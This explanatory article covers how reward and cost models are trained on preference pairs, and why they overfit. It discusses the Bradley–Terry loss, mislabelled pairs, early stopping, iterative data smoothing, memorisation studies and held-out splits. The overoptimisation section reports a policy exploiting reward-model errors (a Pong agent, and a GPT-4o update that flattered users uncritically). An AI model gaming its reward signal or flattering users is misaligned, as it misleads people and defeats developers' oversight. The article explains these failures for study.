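# Early stopping, batch size and overfitting when training reward and cost models on preference data

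## How a reward or cost model is fitted to preference labels

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes an AI system's output, such as an answer to a question or a second of a simulated robot's movement, and returns a single number for how good it is. Developers use one when people can recognise good behaviour but cannot write a formula for it. They collect judgements on a limited number of examples, fit the model so that its scores agree with those judgements, and then use the scores in place of further judgements on outputs that no person will review. A cost model is used in the same way to score how harmful an output is. The system that developers train or select with these scores is called the policy, and the whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) when the judges are people.

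### Pairs and scores

The judgements are usually comparisons. A preference pair consists of two responses to the same prompt, or two stretches of behaviour, and a label for which one a judge preferred. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed contractors two video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game, each 1 to 2 seconds long, and asked which was better. The contractors could also declare a tie. If they said they could not tell, the researchers discarded the pair. Each comparison took 3 to 5 seconds on average. The robotics tasks needed about 700 comparisons and the Atari games 5,500.

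The researchers asked people for comparisons rather than absolute scores because they found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily. On the robotics tasks, fitting to comparisons also worked much better than fitting to true numerical scores, probably because the size of the rewards varied so much. On Atari, neither approach was consistently better.

The reward model for the robotics tasks was a small neural network with two hidden layers of 64 units each. It produced one number per time step, and a clip's score was the sum of those numbers. Reward models for text start from a language model, a far larger network that normally ends in a layer giving a probability to every possible next word or word fragment (a token). In the standard construction, described in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), developers attach a small linear layer, the "head",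 which turns the network's internal representation at the last token of the response into one number. The head starts untrained, while the rest of the network has already been trained on ordinary text. Training on the preference pairs commonly adjusts the whole network.

The trained model's scores have several uses. In reinforcement learning, the reward model scores the policy's outputs, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring outputs more likely. In best-of-N sampling, the policy generates N answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest score, without changing the policy. *Command A* (2025), the AI company Cohere's report on its language model of the same name, also lists evaluation and filtering training data as uses.

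### The Bradley–Terry loss

To learn from a comparison, the model needs a rule that connects two scores to one label. Nearly everyone takes it from a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each item a positive strength p, and the probability that a judge prefers A to B is A's share of the combined strength, p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). Writing each strength as the exponential of a score r, which can be any number, turns this into

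P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Chess players will know the idea from Elo ratings, where the difference between two players' points gives an estimate of who will win. Fitting the reward model then means choosing its parameters so that the labels the judges actually gave come out as probable as possible. That is the same as minimising the average, over all training pairs, of

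loss = −log sigmoid(score of preferred − score of rejected).

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, describes fitting a reward model to preference labels as logistic regression on reward differences. The method is ordinary logistic regression except that a large neural network computes the rewards.

Write d for the gap, the preferred response's score minus the rejected one's. The derivative of the loss with respect to d is sigmoid(d) − 1, so a training step pushes the gap wider with a strength of 1 − sigmoid(d). In words, the weight of a pair is one minus the probability that the model already gives to its label. Some values:

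| Gap d | Probability of the label | Loss | Gradient weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| −3 | 0.05 | 3.05 | 0.95 |

The top row shows an untrained head that gives both responses the same score. If the model scores the preferred response at 1.2 and the other at 0.7, the gap is 0.5, and the pair still has a fairly large effect on the parameter updates. At a gap of 3, the pair has little effect.

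The last row matters most because a labelling mistake can produce it. Suppose that response A is better and the model scores it 3 points higher, but the judge clicked on B by mistake. The gap relative to the label is then −3, and the pair has a weight of 0.95, about twenty times the weight of a correctly labelled pair that the model separates equally well. The loss doesn't distinguish a mistaken click from a pair that the model has scored wrongly. The loss also never reaches zero. Widening a gap from 3 to 6 still lowers it from 0.049 to 0.002, so the model can always reduce its loss on the training pairs by pushing the scores further apart. Both properties help explain why these models overfit.

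Some developers have softened the rule. Christiano and colleagues assumed that a judge answers at random 10% of the time, which keeps the predicted probability of any label at or above 0.05 and reduces the weight of the mislabelled pair from 0.95 to about 0.44. Cohere's developers replaced the hard label with a target probability of 0.999 for their most trusted pairs and 0.5 for trusted ties. With a target t, the weight becomes t − sigmoid(d), which reaches zero when the predicted probability equals the target. That happens at a gap of about 6.9 for a target of 0.999 and at a gap of zero for a tie.

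The weight in the table is only one factor in how far a pair moves the model. *When Distance Distracts* (Xie, Bai and colleagues, 2025) found that the size of the full gradient also grows with the distance between the network's internal representations of the two responses. Two programs that differ by a single bug lie much closer together than a refusal and a harmful answer, so their gradients nearly cancel and the update is weak, even when the model ranks the pair wrongly. Among pairs with nearly the same prediction error, gradient size still rose steadily with distance. Dividing this factor out of the loss improved the paper's reward models, by more than 5% on the reasoning pairs of RewardBench, a standard test set for reward models. A few very dissimilar pairs may therefore account for most of a batch's update.

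The loss depends only on the difference between the two responses' scores, so adding 100 to every score doesn't change any probability. A raw score of 4 therefore means nothing by itself and can't be compared with a 4 from another reward model. Researchers who need comparable scores have to adjust them afterwards. For example, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) shifted each model's scores so that the starting policy's average score was zero.

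Preference labels show only which of two responses is better, but for safety a developer also wants to know whether a response is acceptable. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) introduced a cost model in which a higher score means a more harmful response and zero separates safe from unsafe. The loss includes extra terms, computed from safe-or-unsafe labels on single responses, that keep this boundary at zero.

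### One training run on 1,000 pairs

Suppose a team has 1,000 labelled pairs. It puts 800 in the training set, and only these are used to change the model's parameters. Another 100 form the validation set. The model scores them at intervals during training without learning from them, and the team uses the results to choose its settings and when to stop. Because the team picks settings that happen to do well on those particular pairs, the validation result slightly overstates the final model's performance. The team therefore keeps the last 100 pairs as a test set, which it doesn't use until it has made every choice. Papers don't always use these terms consistently. Gao and colleagues set aside 10% of their 100,000 comparisons as a "test set" and used it to compute what they call validation loss.

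For each update, the team draws a batch of, say, 32 training pairs, computes the average loss on them, and moves each parameter in the direction that reduces it. The learning rate scales the move. The batch size is the number of pairs in the batch, so one full pass over the team's 800 pairs, called an epoch, takes 25 updates at a batch size of 32. At a batch size of 8 it would take 100 updates, each noisier because it rests on fewer labels. Three epochs at a batch size of 32 make 75 updates, by which point the team has trained the model on every pair three times, including the pairs with wrong labels.

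In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, for example, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters for one epoch, with 600 comparisons per update and a learning rate of 0.00001. Their largest dataset had 300,000 comparisons, so training on it took 500 updates.

A checkpoint is a copy of the parameters saved during training. If the team saves one every 5 updates, it has 15 by the end of the third epoch and can go back to any of them. Early stopping means using a checkpoint from before the training loss stops falling, usually the one with the best validation result.

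That result can be the average loss on the validation pairs or the accuracy. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) defines accuracy in the usual way, as the share of unseen pairs in which the preferred response gets the higher score, with equal scores counting as half. A model that ranks 71 of 100 validation pairs correctly, ties on 2 and misranks 27 has an accuracy of 72%. Every misranked pair lowers accuracy by the same amount, but the loss is 3.05 for a pair whose preferred response scores 3 points below the other and only about 0.7 when it scores just below. The checkpoint with the lowest loss can therefore differ from the one with the highest accuracy.

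### Overfitting and overoptimisation

Suppose the team's model ranks 75% of the training pairs and 72% of the validation pairs correctly after one epoch, but 96% and 67% after three. The model has overfitted, getting better at the pairs it trained on and worse at pairs it has not seen. *Command A* reports a severe case at Cohere, in which reward models tended to memorise the data and performance collapsed on a second epoch over the same pairs. Cohere then trained for a single epoch on about 4 million lower-quality examples, followed by a separate stage on about 350,000 better ones.

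Overoptimisation comes later, when a policy is trained against the reward model and its score keeps rising while its true quality falls. Gao and colleagues measured this using a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges, because collecting enough human labels would have cost too much. They used this model to label all the comparisons, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Next, they optimised a policy against a small model, by reinforcement learning or best-of-N sampling, and scored the results with the large model. The small model's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose, peaked and then fell. The study used GPT-3-era models and treated a learned model's scores as the truth, but the problem has since appeared in products.

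Lambert's lecture *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation* describes the best-known case of over-optimization. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that validated nearly anything a user said, including one user's claim to be both a god and a prophet. Part of its training signal came from a reward model trained on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and during reinforcement learning that part outweighed the main rewards. The update did well on offline benchmarks and users in trial comparisons preferred it, but some expert testers said it felt off. OpenAI withdrew it three days after release.

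Lambert distinguishes overfitting, where training and held-out accuracy measure the same task on different data, from overoptimisation, where the policy does improve on the measure but the measure is wrong. The two failures therefore need different checks. A validation set of preference pairs will catch overfitting, but it can easily miss overoptimisation because its pairs resemble the training pairs, and a policy optimised to score well drifts towards outputs that resemble neither. In the GPT-4o case, a reward model could presumably have predicted held-out thumbs-up clicks very well, and training against it could still have led to the same flattery. To catch overoptimisation, somebody has to judge the policy's own outputs by a standard other than the reward model.

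An overfitted reward model contains errors that a policy can exploit, and Lambert counts such errors among the sources of overoptimisation. A reward model can also fail without memorising its training data. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their comparisons at the start of training instead of throughout, the reward model captured only part of what mattered in Pong. The agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence.

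Some errors in a reward model are harmless. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a reward model whose scores are all too high by the same constant. It still ranks every set of answers correctly, so best-of-N sampling picks the same answers as it would with the true reward. Errors matter when they favour particular kinds of output, because a policy trained on the scores will produce more of those outputs.

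## Why preference-trained models overfit

The Bradley–Terry loss always falls as the preferred response's score rises further above the rejected one's, and it gives the most weight to labels that contradict the model's scores. These properties are harmful mainly because a large network can memorize individual pairs as well as learn rules that hold across many, and memorizing is easiest when there are few labels.

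### Gaps without an upper limit

Disagreement between judges normally keeps the gap between two responses' scores finite. If 100 people compare the same two responses and 73 prefer A, the average loss is lowest when the model gives A a 73% chance, which corresponds to a gap of about 1. A wider gap adds more loss on the 27 dissenting labels than it removes on the other 73. When a pair has only one label, the data don't limit the gap in this way.

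The model can widen every score gap at once only if it can separate the training pairs, meaning that it scores the preferred response higher in all of them. Once it does, doubling every score lowers the loss on every pair, and doubling them again lowers it further, so training has no finite end point. Separating the pairs is easy when there are few of them. Llama 3.2 1B, a small open language model, represents each token as 2,048 numbers. A linear head on these numbers can fit any labelling of 800 pairs, even a random one, provided that the 800 differences between preferred and rejected representations are linearly independent. Training the rest of the network as well adds about a billion adjustable parameters.

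The growth slows because a pair's weight shrinks as its gap widens. Under plain gradient descent on a single gap, going from 0 to 6 takes about 18 times as many steps as going from 0 to 3, and reaching 9 takes about 20 times as many as reaching 6. In practice, the length of the run therefore limits how large the scores get.

Scaling up a model's scores doesn't change its rankings, but it can greatly increase the validation loss. Suppose a model ranks 72 of 100 validation pairs correctly with a score gap of 1 and misranks the other 28 with a gap of −1. Its average loss is 0.59. Multiplying all its scores by 3 leaves the accuracy at 72% but raises the loss to 0.89, which is worse than the 0.69 that a model would get by giving every response the same score. When validation loss rises while accuracy stays flat, the cause may therefore be inflated scores rather than worse ranking.

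### Wrong labels late in training

Accuracy itself falls when the model starts to learn the mistakes in its data. Suppose that the team with 800 training pairs has 80 wrong labels, and that its model has found a good general rule that scores the better response higher by the same gap in every pair.

At the start, every gap is zero and each pair has a weight of 0.5, so the 720 correct labels outweigh the 80 wrong ones by 360 to 40. When the gap reaches 2.2, each correct pair has a weight of 0.1 and each wrong pair a weight of 0.9, so both groups have a total weight of 72. At that point the training loss is about 0.33, and the general rule can't lower it any further.

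No model can expect to do better than that on unseen pairs with the same error rate. A model can do better on the training pairs, but only by treating the 80 mislabelled pairs differently from the other 720, and only incidental details, such as an unusual name or phrase, distinguish them. A model that uses those details to fit a wrong label also changes its scores for unseen responses that share them. From this point on, a falling training loss is a sign of memorisation.

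Real datasets contain many labels that a general rule will contradict. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, trained ten reward models on the same human-labelled dialogues, shuffling the order each time. For each training pair, they averaged the ten gaps between the preferred reply's score and the rejected reply's score. The average was below zero for about a quarter of the pairs, so the models on average still disagreed with those labels after training on them. In one such pair, someone asked how to study for a test efficiently, and the labeller preferred "That's a tough one" to a paragraph of sensible advice. The average gap was −5.86, which gives the pair a weight of 0.997 in the loss gradient.

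To check whether the models or the labels were wrong, Wang and colleagues sorted the validation pairs by average gap and had GPT-4 relabel them. GPT-4 agreed with the original label on 96% of the 500 pairs with the highest gaps, but on only 16% of the 500 with the lowest. They also split the training data into tenths by gap and trained a new reward model on each. Training on the two tenths with the lowest gaps made validation results worse, and the models trained on the next two were about 50% accurate, the same as guessing. Many of the suspect labels were therefore probably wrong, but some may have been right, since a language model used as a judge can share a reward model's biases, such as a bias toward long answers.

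### An example with three options

In a smaller setting the damage from one bad label can be calculated exactly. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024), in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, replaced the network with a table that holds one score for each option. In their example, option 1 has a true score of 1 and options 2 and 3 have true scores of 0, so a judge prefers option 1 to either of the others with probability 0.73. The dataset compares options 1 and 2 a thousand times, but options 1 and 3 only once. With probability 0.27, the judge prefers option 3 in that single comparison. The counts are then about as follows:

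| Option | True score | Wins | Losses | Net wins | Fully fitted score (option 2 = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 731 | 270 | 461 | about 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 269 | 731 | −462 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | infinite |

Full fitting estimates the gap between options 1 and 2 almost exactly, because a thousand labels with some disagreement are enough to determine it. But it also scores option 3 infinitely higher than option 1 because of a single label. A policy that maximises these scores always picks option 3 and earns a true reward of 0 instead of 1. If that label favours option 1 instead, option 1 scores highest, but its fitted gap over option 3 is again infinite when the true gap is 1.

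More data doesn't remove the problem if some options remain rare. For any dataset of more than 500 comparisons, Zhu and colleagues construct a three-option problem in which the misleading case has at least a 9% chance of arising. Adding rare options makes it more likely. With ten options that are each compared with option 1 only once, there is a 96% chance that at least one of the ten labels is misleading. The construction imitates training with about as many labels as separate things to learn, some much rarer than others. A team with a few hundred pairs is in roughly this situation.

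If all scores start out equal and training stops after one gradient step on the whole dataset, every comparison has a weight of 0.5. Each win therefore raises an option's score by a fixed amount, and each loss lowers it by the same amount. The difference between two options' scores is then proportional to the difference in their net wins, a result called the one-step theorem. With a learning rate of 1 and the loss averaged over all 1,001 comparisons, the scores are about 0.23 for option 1, 0.0005 for option 3 and −0.23 for option 2. Option 1 ranks first, and the misleading label has barely changed the scores.

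Early stopping works here because the model learns preferences supported by many labels long before it learns one supported by a single label, which leaves a wide margin for stopping. With plain gradient descent on the average loss and a learning rate of 0.1, the gap between options 1 and 2 comes within 5% of its true value after about 70 steps. Option 3 takes about 6,000 steps to overtake option 1, because its one comparison contributes only a thousandth of the average loss.

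Stopping after one step, however, leaves the gap between options 1 and 2 at 0.46, less than half its true size. It also ranks options by net wins, which favours those the dataset compares most often. An option that wins 550 of 1,000 comparisons has 100 net wins, while one that wins all of its 20 comparisons has only 20, so the mediocre option would rank higher.

### From a table to a neural network

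The theorem doesn't apply directly to a real reward model. In the table, a comparison between options 1 and 3 doesn't change option 2's score, but a network scores all responses with the same parameters, so every update changes every response's score. Most responses also appear in only one or two comparisons, so counting a response's wins provides very little information.

Early training resembles counting wins for features of responses. If the score is a weighted sum of features and all the weights start at zero, one gradient step gives each feature a weight proportional to how much more of it the preferred responses contain than the rejected ones, summed over all pairs. Features that recur across the dataset get large weights, and a feature that occurs in one mislabelled pair gets a tiny one. But a frequent feature is not always a good reason to prefer a response. If judges in the dataset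 usually chose the longer answer, length is one of the first things the model learns, and stopping at any point after the first few updates will not remove it.

Overfitting also depends on the optimiser. Developers usually train reward models with Adam or its variant AdamW rather than plain gradient descent. Adam divides each parameter's step by a running estimate of the size of that parameter's gradients, so parameters with small gradients move about as far as parameters with large ones. In the three-option example, the first full-dataset Adam step moves options 1 and 3 up by the same amount, although one has 461 net wins and the other has 1. This single update removes the protection that the theorem describes. Option 3 then pulls ahead, because the gradient on option 1 shrinks as its gap to option 2 approaches the right size, while the gradient on option 3 barely changes.

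That case is extreme because the table gives option 3 its own parameter. In a network, the gradient on each parameter mixes contributions from many pairs, so Adam can't isolate one pair in this way. The example still shows that the theorem can't be used to calculate a safe number of steps. For networks, the evidence for stopping early comes from experiments.

### Iterative data smoothing

Zhu and colleagues also proposed a way to train for longer without fitting the bad labels. Iterative data smoothing gradually replaces each label with the model's own prediction:

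1. Give every pair a label y, equal to 1 if the judge preferred the first response and 0 if the judge preferred the second.
2. Train the reward model for one epoch on the current labels.
3. For every pair, compute p, the probability that the updated model gives to the first response being preferred.
4. Replace y with (1 − β)y + βp, where β is a number between 0 and 1.
5. Go back to step 2, and stop when the scores no longer change.

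Suppose a pair has a label of 1, but the model gives it a probability of only 0.2 after the first epoch. With β at 0.7, the new label is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.44, and the pair's weight falls from 0.8 to 0.24. If the prediction stays at 0.2 through the next epoch, the label drops to 0.27 and the weight to 0.07, so the pair has little further effect on training.

The argument for the method depends on how quickly the scores change relative to the labels. If the dataset compares a pair of options many times, their scores change faster and settle near their true values before the labels have moved much. If it compares them only a few times, the labels change faster and drift towards 0.5, which keeps the two scores close together. Rarely compared options therefore stay near their starting scores instead of diverging to infinity.

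This method is closer to a gradual form of early stopping than to a replacement for it. Step 4 cuts the remaining weight of every pair by the same fraction, whether its label is right or wrong, so with β at 0.7 each new epoch begins with 30% of the training signal it would otherwise have. Zhu and colleagues also prove that, with unlimited data, the method stops changing the scores only when they are all equal, so running it for long enough would erase everything the model had learned. They tried a variant that weights each pair by the model's confidence and can settle at the true score differences, but in preliminary tests it did worse and overfitted.

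The first experiments used the table, with 60 comparisons among 10 or 20 options. Ordinary training overfitted, as did a method that subtracts a penalty from the scores of rarely compared options. With data smoothing, the loss kept falling until it levelled off. These results come from a single random seed.

The neural experiments used reward models with 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. As in the overoptimisation study by Gao and colleagues, a larger model replaced human judges. This model had 6 billion parameters and was trained on human labels from the helpful and harmless dialogue dataset that Wang and colleagues also used. The batch size was 128, the learning rate 0.00001 and β 0.7. Ordinary training began to overfit after one to two epochs, while the held-out loss under data smoothing fell steadily until it converged. The researchers then picked the checkpoint with the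 lowest validation loss from each method and trained a policy against it. The policy's true reward started to fall within a few thousand steps with the ordinary reward model but kept rising with the smoothed one.

On a second dataset, of summaries, ordinary training barely lost any test accuracy, but the resulting policies still differed substantially. A small difference in accuracy on held-out pairs can evidently accompany a larger difference between the resulting policies.

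These results are better evidence for the method than for the theory behind it. A β of 0.7 replaces most of each label after a single epoch, whereas the theory assumes that labels for well-covered comparisons change slowly. The researchers also found that returning to the best checkpoint at the end of each epoch helped, because a bad set of new labels could damage the model. Part of the benefit may therefore come from ordinary checkpoint selection. The largest model had 3 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

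### Which pairs a reward model memorises

Zhu and colleagues attribute overfitting to variance, meaning chance patterns in a limited sample of labels, and note that bias may also contribute. More recent evidence suggests that bias does contribute. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, measured memorisation separately for each preference pair.

Their measure, counterfactual memorisation, compares models that trained on a pair with models that didn't:

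memorisation = average probability of the label when the pair is in the training data − average probability of the label when it is held out.

If models give a preference label a probability of 0.95 when trained on the pair and 0.40 when trained without it, the pair's memorisation score is 0.55. If the probabilities are 0.95 and 0.93, the score is only 0.02, because the models can predict the label almost as well from the rest of the data.

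Estimating this takes many training runs, so the researchers made 25 splits of each dataset and trained a reward model based on Llama 3.2 1B on each split. Each pair was in the training data 20 times and held out 5 times. They kept all of a user's pairs on the same side of a split so that the model couldn't learn a person's tastes from training pairs and apply them to held-out ones. The datasets were PRISM, with about 58,000 pairs from 1,400 users and responses from 21 language models, and the English part of Community Alignment, with 137,000 pairs from about 770 users and responses from a single model.

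All runs lasted three epochs, which was deliberately too long. Validation accuracy was highest after one epoch, at 65% on PRISM and 72% on Community Alignment, and fell to 63% and 69% by the end of the third. The training loss also dropped sharply at the start of each new epoch, as expected if the model had memorised pairs from earlier epochs.

Most pairs needed little memorisation. To find out what set the others apart, Verhoeven and colleagues described every response with 84 features, such as its length, its politeness and whether it refused a request. They used a small neural network to predict each pair's memorisation from the differences between its two responses, along with information about the users and datasets. They then estimated how much each feature contributed to the predictions.

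A large group of the memorised pairs went against shortcuts the reward models had learned, such as preferring longer and more complex answers and answers that complied with the request. The models applied these shortcuts to held-out pairs even when the user had chosen a short answer or a refusal, and they got such pairs right mainly when they had trained on them. In PRISM, the preferred response in the most heavily memorised pairs was typically brief, sometimes a single word. The reward models also learned from the style of the responses which of the 21 language models users tended to like, and memorised the cases where a user preferred a less popular one. This memorisation is expected, because the loss gives correct exceptions to a rule the same large weight as mistakes.

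In the Community Alignment dataset, preference pairs from users with at most a secondary education were unusually hard to predict when held out and accounted for much of the memorisation. This was an artefact of data collection. The researchers found no difference in these users' English or choice of topics, but nearly all of them had joined in a second round of recruitment.

More surprisingly, models also memorised pairs with a clear winner. PRISM's users rated each response from 1 to 100, and the larger the difference between the two ratings, the higher the probability that trained models gave to the label, but held-out predictions hardly improved. Verhoeven and colleagues call this misallocated memorisation because an ideal model would predict the clear cases from general rules and memorise only the close calls.

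The training loss on PRISM included a term based on the difference in ratings, which could have produced part of the effect directly. But the loss on Community Alignment had no such term, and a rougher estimate of how clear each preference was predicted memorisation there too. The measure of memorisation also uses probabilities instead of correct rankings, so a pair whose probability rises from 0.75 to 0.99 counts as partly memorised even though the model ranks it correctly both times. Some of the effect may therefore come from score gaps growing without limit on pairs where they are easy to widen.

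The study's estimate for any single pair is noisy because it uses only five held-out runs, and the features explained only 33% to 39% of the variation in memorisation. The results are associations, so they don't prove that, say, brevity causes memorisation. To save computing time, the researchers trained only added parameters equal to about 2% of the model, a method that earlier work found memorises less than training the whole network. A smaller set of runs on PRISM with a 3-billion-parameter model showed the same overall pattern, with slightly more memorisation.

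Stopping after one epoch prevents the model from memorising the exceptions to a shortcut, but the model still learns the shortcut.

### Spread in the hidden states

Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, looked for the growing gaps inside the network. The head computes the score from the last token's internal representation, called the hidden state, and the score can be written as

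score = (length of the head's weight vector) × (length of the hidden state) × (cosine of the angle between them).

To widen the gap between the scores of preferred and rejected responses, training has to change the head, the hidden states, or both. The head's length starts at about 1, and in four small Llama and Qwen models it was still within about 2% of 1 after training, so the growth has to come from the hidden states. Over one epoch, the distance between the hidden states of preferred and rejected responses increased steadily. It also varied more across pairs, and more pairs ended up very far apart. This growth can reinforce itself because the head's gradient is proportional to the distance, as Xie and colleagues also emphasised.

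Hong and colleagues argue that the spread in the lengths of hidden states is the main cause of poor generalisation. A reward model that has learned to express confidence through length will give unreliable scores to unfamiliar responses, whose hidden states may be longer or shorter for unrelated reasons. Their remedy, batch sum-to-zero regularisation, adds a penalty to the loss:

total loss = Bradley–Terry loss + λ × (average score of all responses in the batch)².

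They trained on 51,200 pairs, again with a stronger reward model in place of human judges, and tested on four kinds of data: familiar prompts with responses from familiar language models, new prompts, responses from new language models, and both new at once. They compared rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. For one ordinary reward model, tau was 0.705 on new prompts and 0.587 when the responses also came from new models. Unfamiliar styles were thus a larger obstacle than unfamiliar prompts. *reWordBench* (2025) found a similar weakness in leading reward models, which performed substantially worse when their inputs were altered in ways that should not have changed the ranking. The paper suggests that recent gains on standard benchmarks may be partly due to overfitting.

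The penalty gave the best agreement with the stronger model on all four kinds of data. Other losses behaved roughly as the account predicts. A loss that pushes gaps even wider did worse than the ordinary loss, and a loss that stops pushing once a gap reaches a set size sometimes did better. Removing the effect of score size gave worse results everywhere, so the size of a score seems to carry some useful information.

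It is less clear why the penalty works. Its formula contains only the batch's average score, so its direct pull is the same on every score in the batch. Hong and colleagues explain that it restrains extreme scores, and their derivation has it pull on each response in proportion to that response's own score, but a batch with one score of 50 and another of −50 incurs no penalty if the rest average zero. Shifting all scores equally doesn't affect the Bradley–Terry loss, so any effect on the gaps between scores must be indirect, perhaps because the head has no constant term and the network can shift its scores only by changing the hidden states. Centring scores doesn't always prevent overfitting. Verhoeven and colleagues also added a centring penalty to their loss, and their models still did best after one epoch.

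Results with an 8-billion-parameter model on RM-Bench, a public test of reward models, show a trade-off:

| Penalty strength λ | Hard pairs | Normal pairs | Easy pairs | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary loss) | 47.8% | 74.0% | 88.4% | 70.1% |
| 0.0001 | 47.9% | 74.3% | 87.4% | 69.9% |
| 0.001 | 52.1% | 73.5% | 85.0% | 70.2% |
| 0.01 | 55.7% | 72.5% | 81.9% | 70.0% |

The strongest penalty raised accuracy by about 8 points on hard pairs, where the responses differ only subtly, and lowered it by about 6 on easy ones, leaving overall accuracy unchanged. The trade may still be worthwhile, because RM-Bench found that accuracy on hard pairs best predicts how well a policy trained on the scores will do, while accuracy on easy pairs barely predicts it. The ordinary model in this comparison was another team's published checkpoint, so differences in training could explain part of the change,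 although the model trained with the weakest penalty performed almost identically to it.

Policies trained with the two reward models differed mainly in the length of their answers. With λ at 0.001, the policy's answers averaged 1,337 units of length, compared with 2,180 for the policy trained on ordinary scores. Their win rates were 9.0% and 8.4%, respectively, on AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 compares answers and the scoring corrects for length.

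## Holding out labels and measuring generalisation

A validation set can reveal overfitting only if its pairs are new to the model. Preference pairs come in groups, so a random tenth held out for validation often isn't new, because it includes pairs from the same groups as the training pairs.

### What to keep together

Developers often ask a judge to compare several responses to one prompt at once. In OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) had labellers rank four to nine responses at a time. Ranking K responses gives K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so each task produced between 6 and 36 pairs. Dai and colleagues collected three to six responses per prompt, which gives 3 to 15 pairs.

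Suppose a judge ranks four responses A, B, C and D from best to worst, and the team randomly puts each of the six pairs in the training set with 80% probability, and otherwise in the validation set. The training set might then contain "A beats B" and "B beats C", and the validation set "A beats C". A model that has memorised a high score for A and a low one for C gets the validation pair right without having learned what makes a response good. Each pair shares a response with four of the other five, so a validation pair has a 99.8% chance (1 − 0.2⁴) of sharing a response with at least one training pair.

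The remedy is to assign whole prompts, with all their responses and pairs, to one set. For a simulated robot, the unit is the trajectory, the full recording of one attempt, because neighbouring clips show nearly the same movement. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) recommends assigning each prompt to a set by its hash, a number that a fixed function computes from the prompt's text. A random shuffle, even with a fixed seed, can move old prompts to a different set when the dataset grows.

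Kirin (2026) reports in *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* that a data leak inflated a result in the paper's first version. Kirin had trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a language model's internal representations, to tell which of two replies a person preferred. Each pair of replies supplied two rows of data, one the exact negative of the other. The first version split the data by row, so one row of a pair could be in the training set and the other in the test set. The probe's accuracy was 84.5% with this split and about 61% when the data were split by pair.

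A second probe, which classified one reply at a time, scored 21.75%, far below chance. For 74% of its test replies, the other reply in the pair was in the training data with the opposite label, and the probe tended to predict that label. Mirror-image rows are an extreme leak, and shared responses will probably distort results less. The check for both is that no prompt appears in more than one set.

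A split by prompt only measures performance on new prompts with familiar labellers. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, advise splitting by whatever will be new when the model is used. Ouyang and colleagues split their data by customer, so no customer's prompts were in both training and validation. They also divided their labellers into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6% for unfamiliar labellers, compared with 72.4% for familiar ones.

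A difference between the training and validation sets can also look like overfitting. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, found that the training split of a well-known summarisation dataset has 47 pairings of policies and the validation split has 241. They attribute their reward models' lower validation accuracy to the pairings not seen in training.

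The test pairs also can't be used to choose any settings or the stopping point. *HARVE* (2026), which edits reward models to make them harder to exploit, shows one way to divide a small dataset. Of 784 pairs from professional domains, it used 157 for fitting, 79 to choose the strength of the edit and 548 only for the final test.

### How precise a held-out accuracy is

If a model ranks a share p of n independent pairs correctly, the standard error of its accuracy is √(p(1 − p)/n), and a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side. At an accuracy of 70%:

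| Held-out pairs | Standard error (points) | 95% interval (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.6 | ±9.0 |
| 200 | 3.2 | ±6.4 |
| 500 | 2.0 | ±4.0 |
| 2,000 | 1.0 | ±2.0 |
| 8,000 | 0.5 | ±1.0 |

Halving the interval takes four times as many labels. The team with 100 test pairs and a measured accuracy of 72% can conclude only that the true figure is probably between 63% and 81%. Even the four preference datasets in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026), with test sets of 915 to 2,332 pairs, give intervals of about ±3 to ±2 points at 70% accuracy.

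Developers often look for improvements smaller than the sampling error of a small validation set. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, found that doubling the training data raised a reward model's validation accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points. A validation set of 200 pairs is far too small to measure such a gain reliably.

The table also understates the uncertainty when several pairs come from one prompt, because a model that misjudges one of them is more likely to misjudge the others. If each prompt supplies m pairs and the correlation between their results is ρ, the standard error grows by a factor of √(1 + (m − 1)ρ). With six pairs per prompt and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 1.4, so 200 pairs give the same precision as 100 independent ones. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, made this kind of correction for a reading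 test with many questions about each passage, and the standard error tripled. For a fixed labelling budget, a held-out set should therefore contain many prompts with few pairs each.

### Choosing among checkpoints

The team in the example has 15 checkpoints and 100 validation pairs. If every checkpoint had a true accuracy of 70% and their results varied independently, the best of the 15 would score about 78% on average by luck. In practice, checkpoints from one run misrank mostly the same pairs, which makes the effect smaller. With a correlation of 0.8 between their results, the best would still score about 73.6%. With the same correlation and 2,000 validation pairs, it would score 70.8%.

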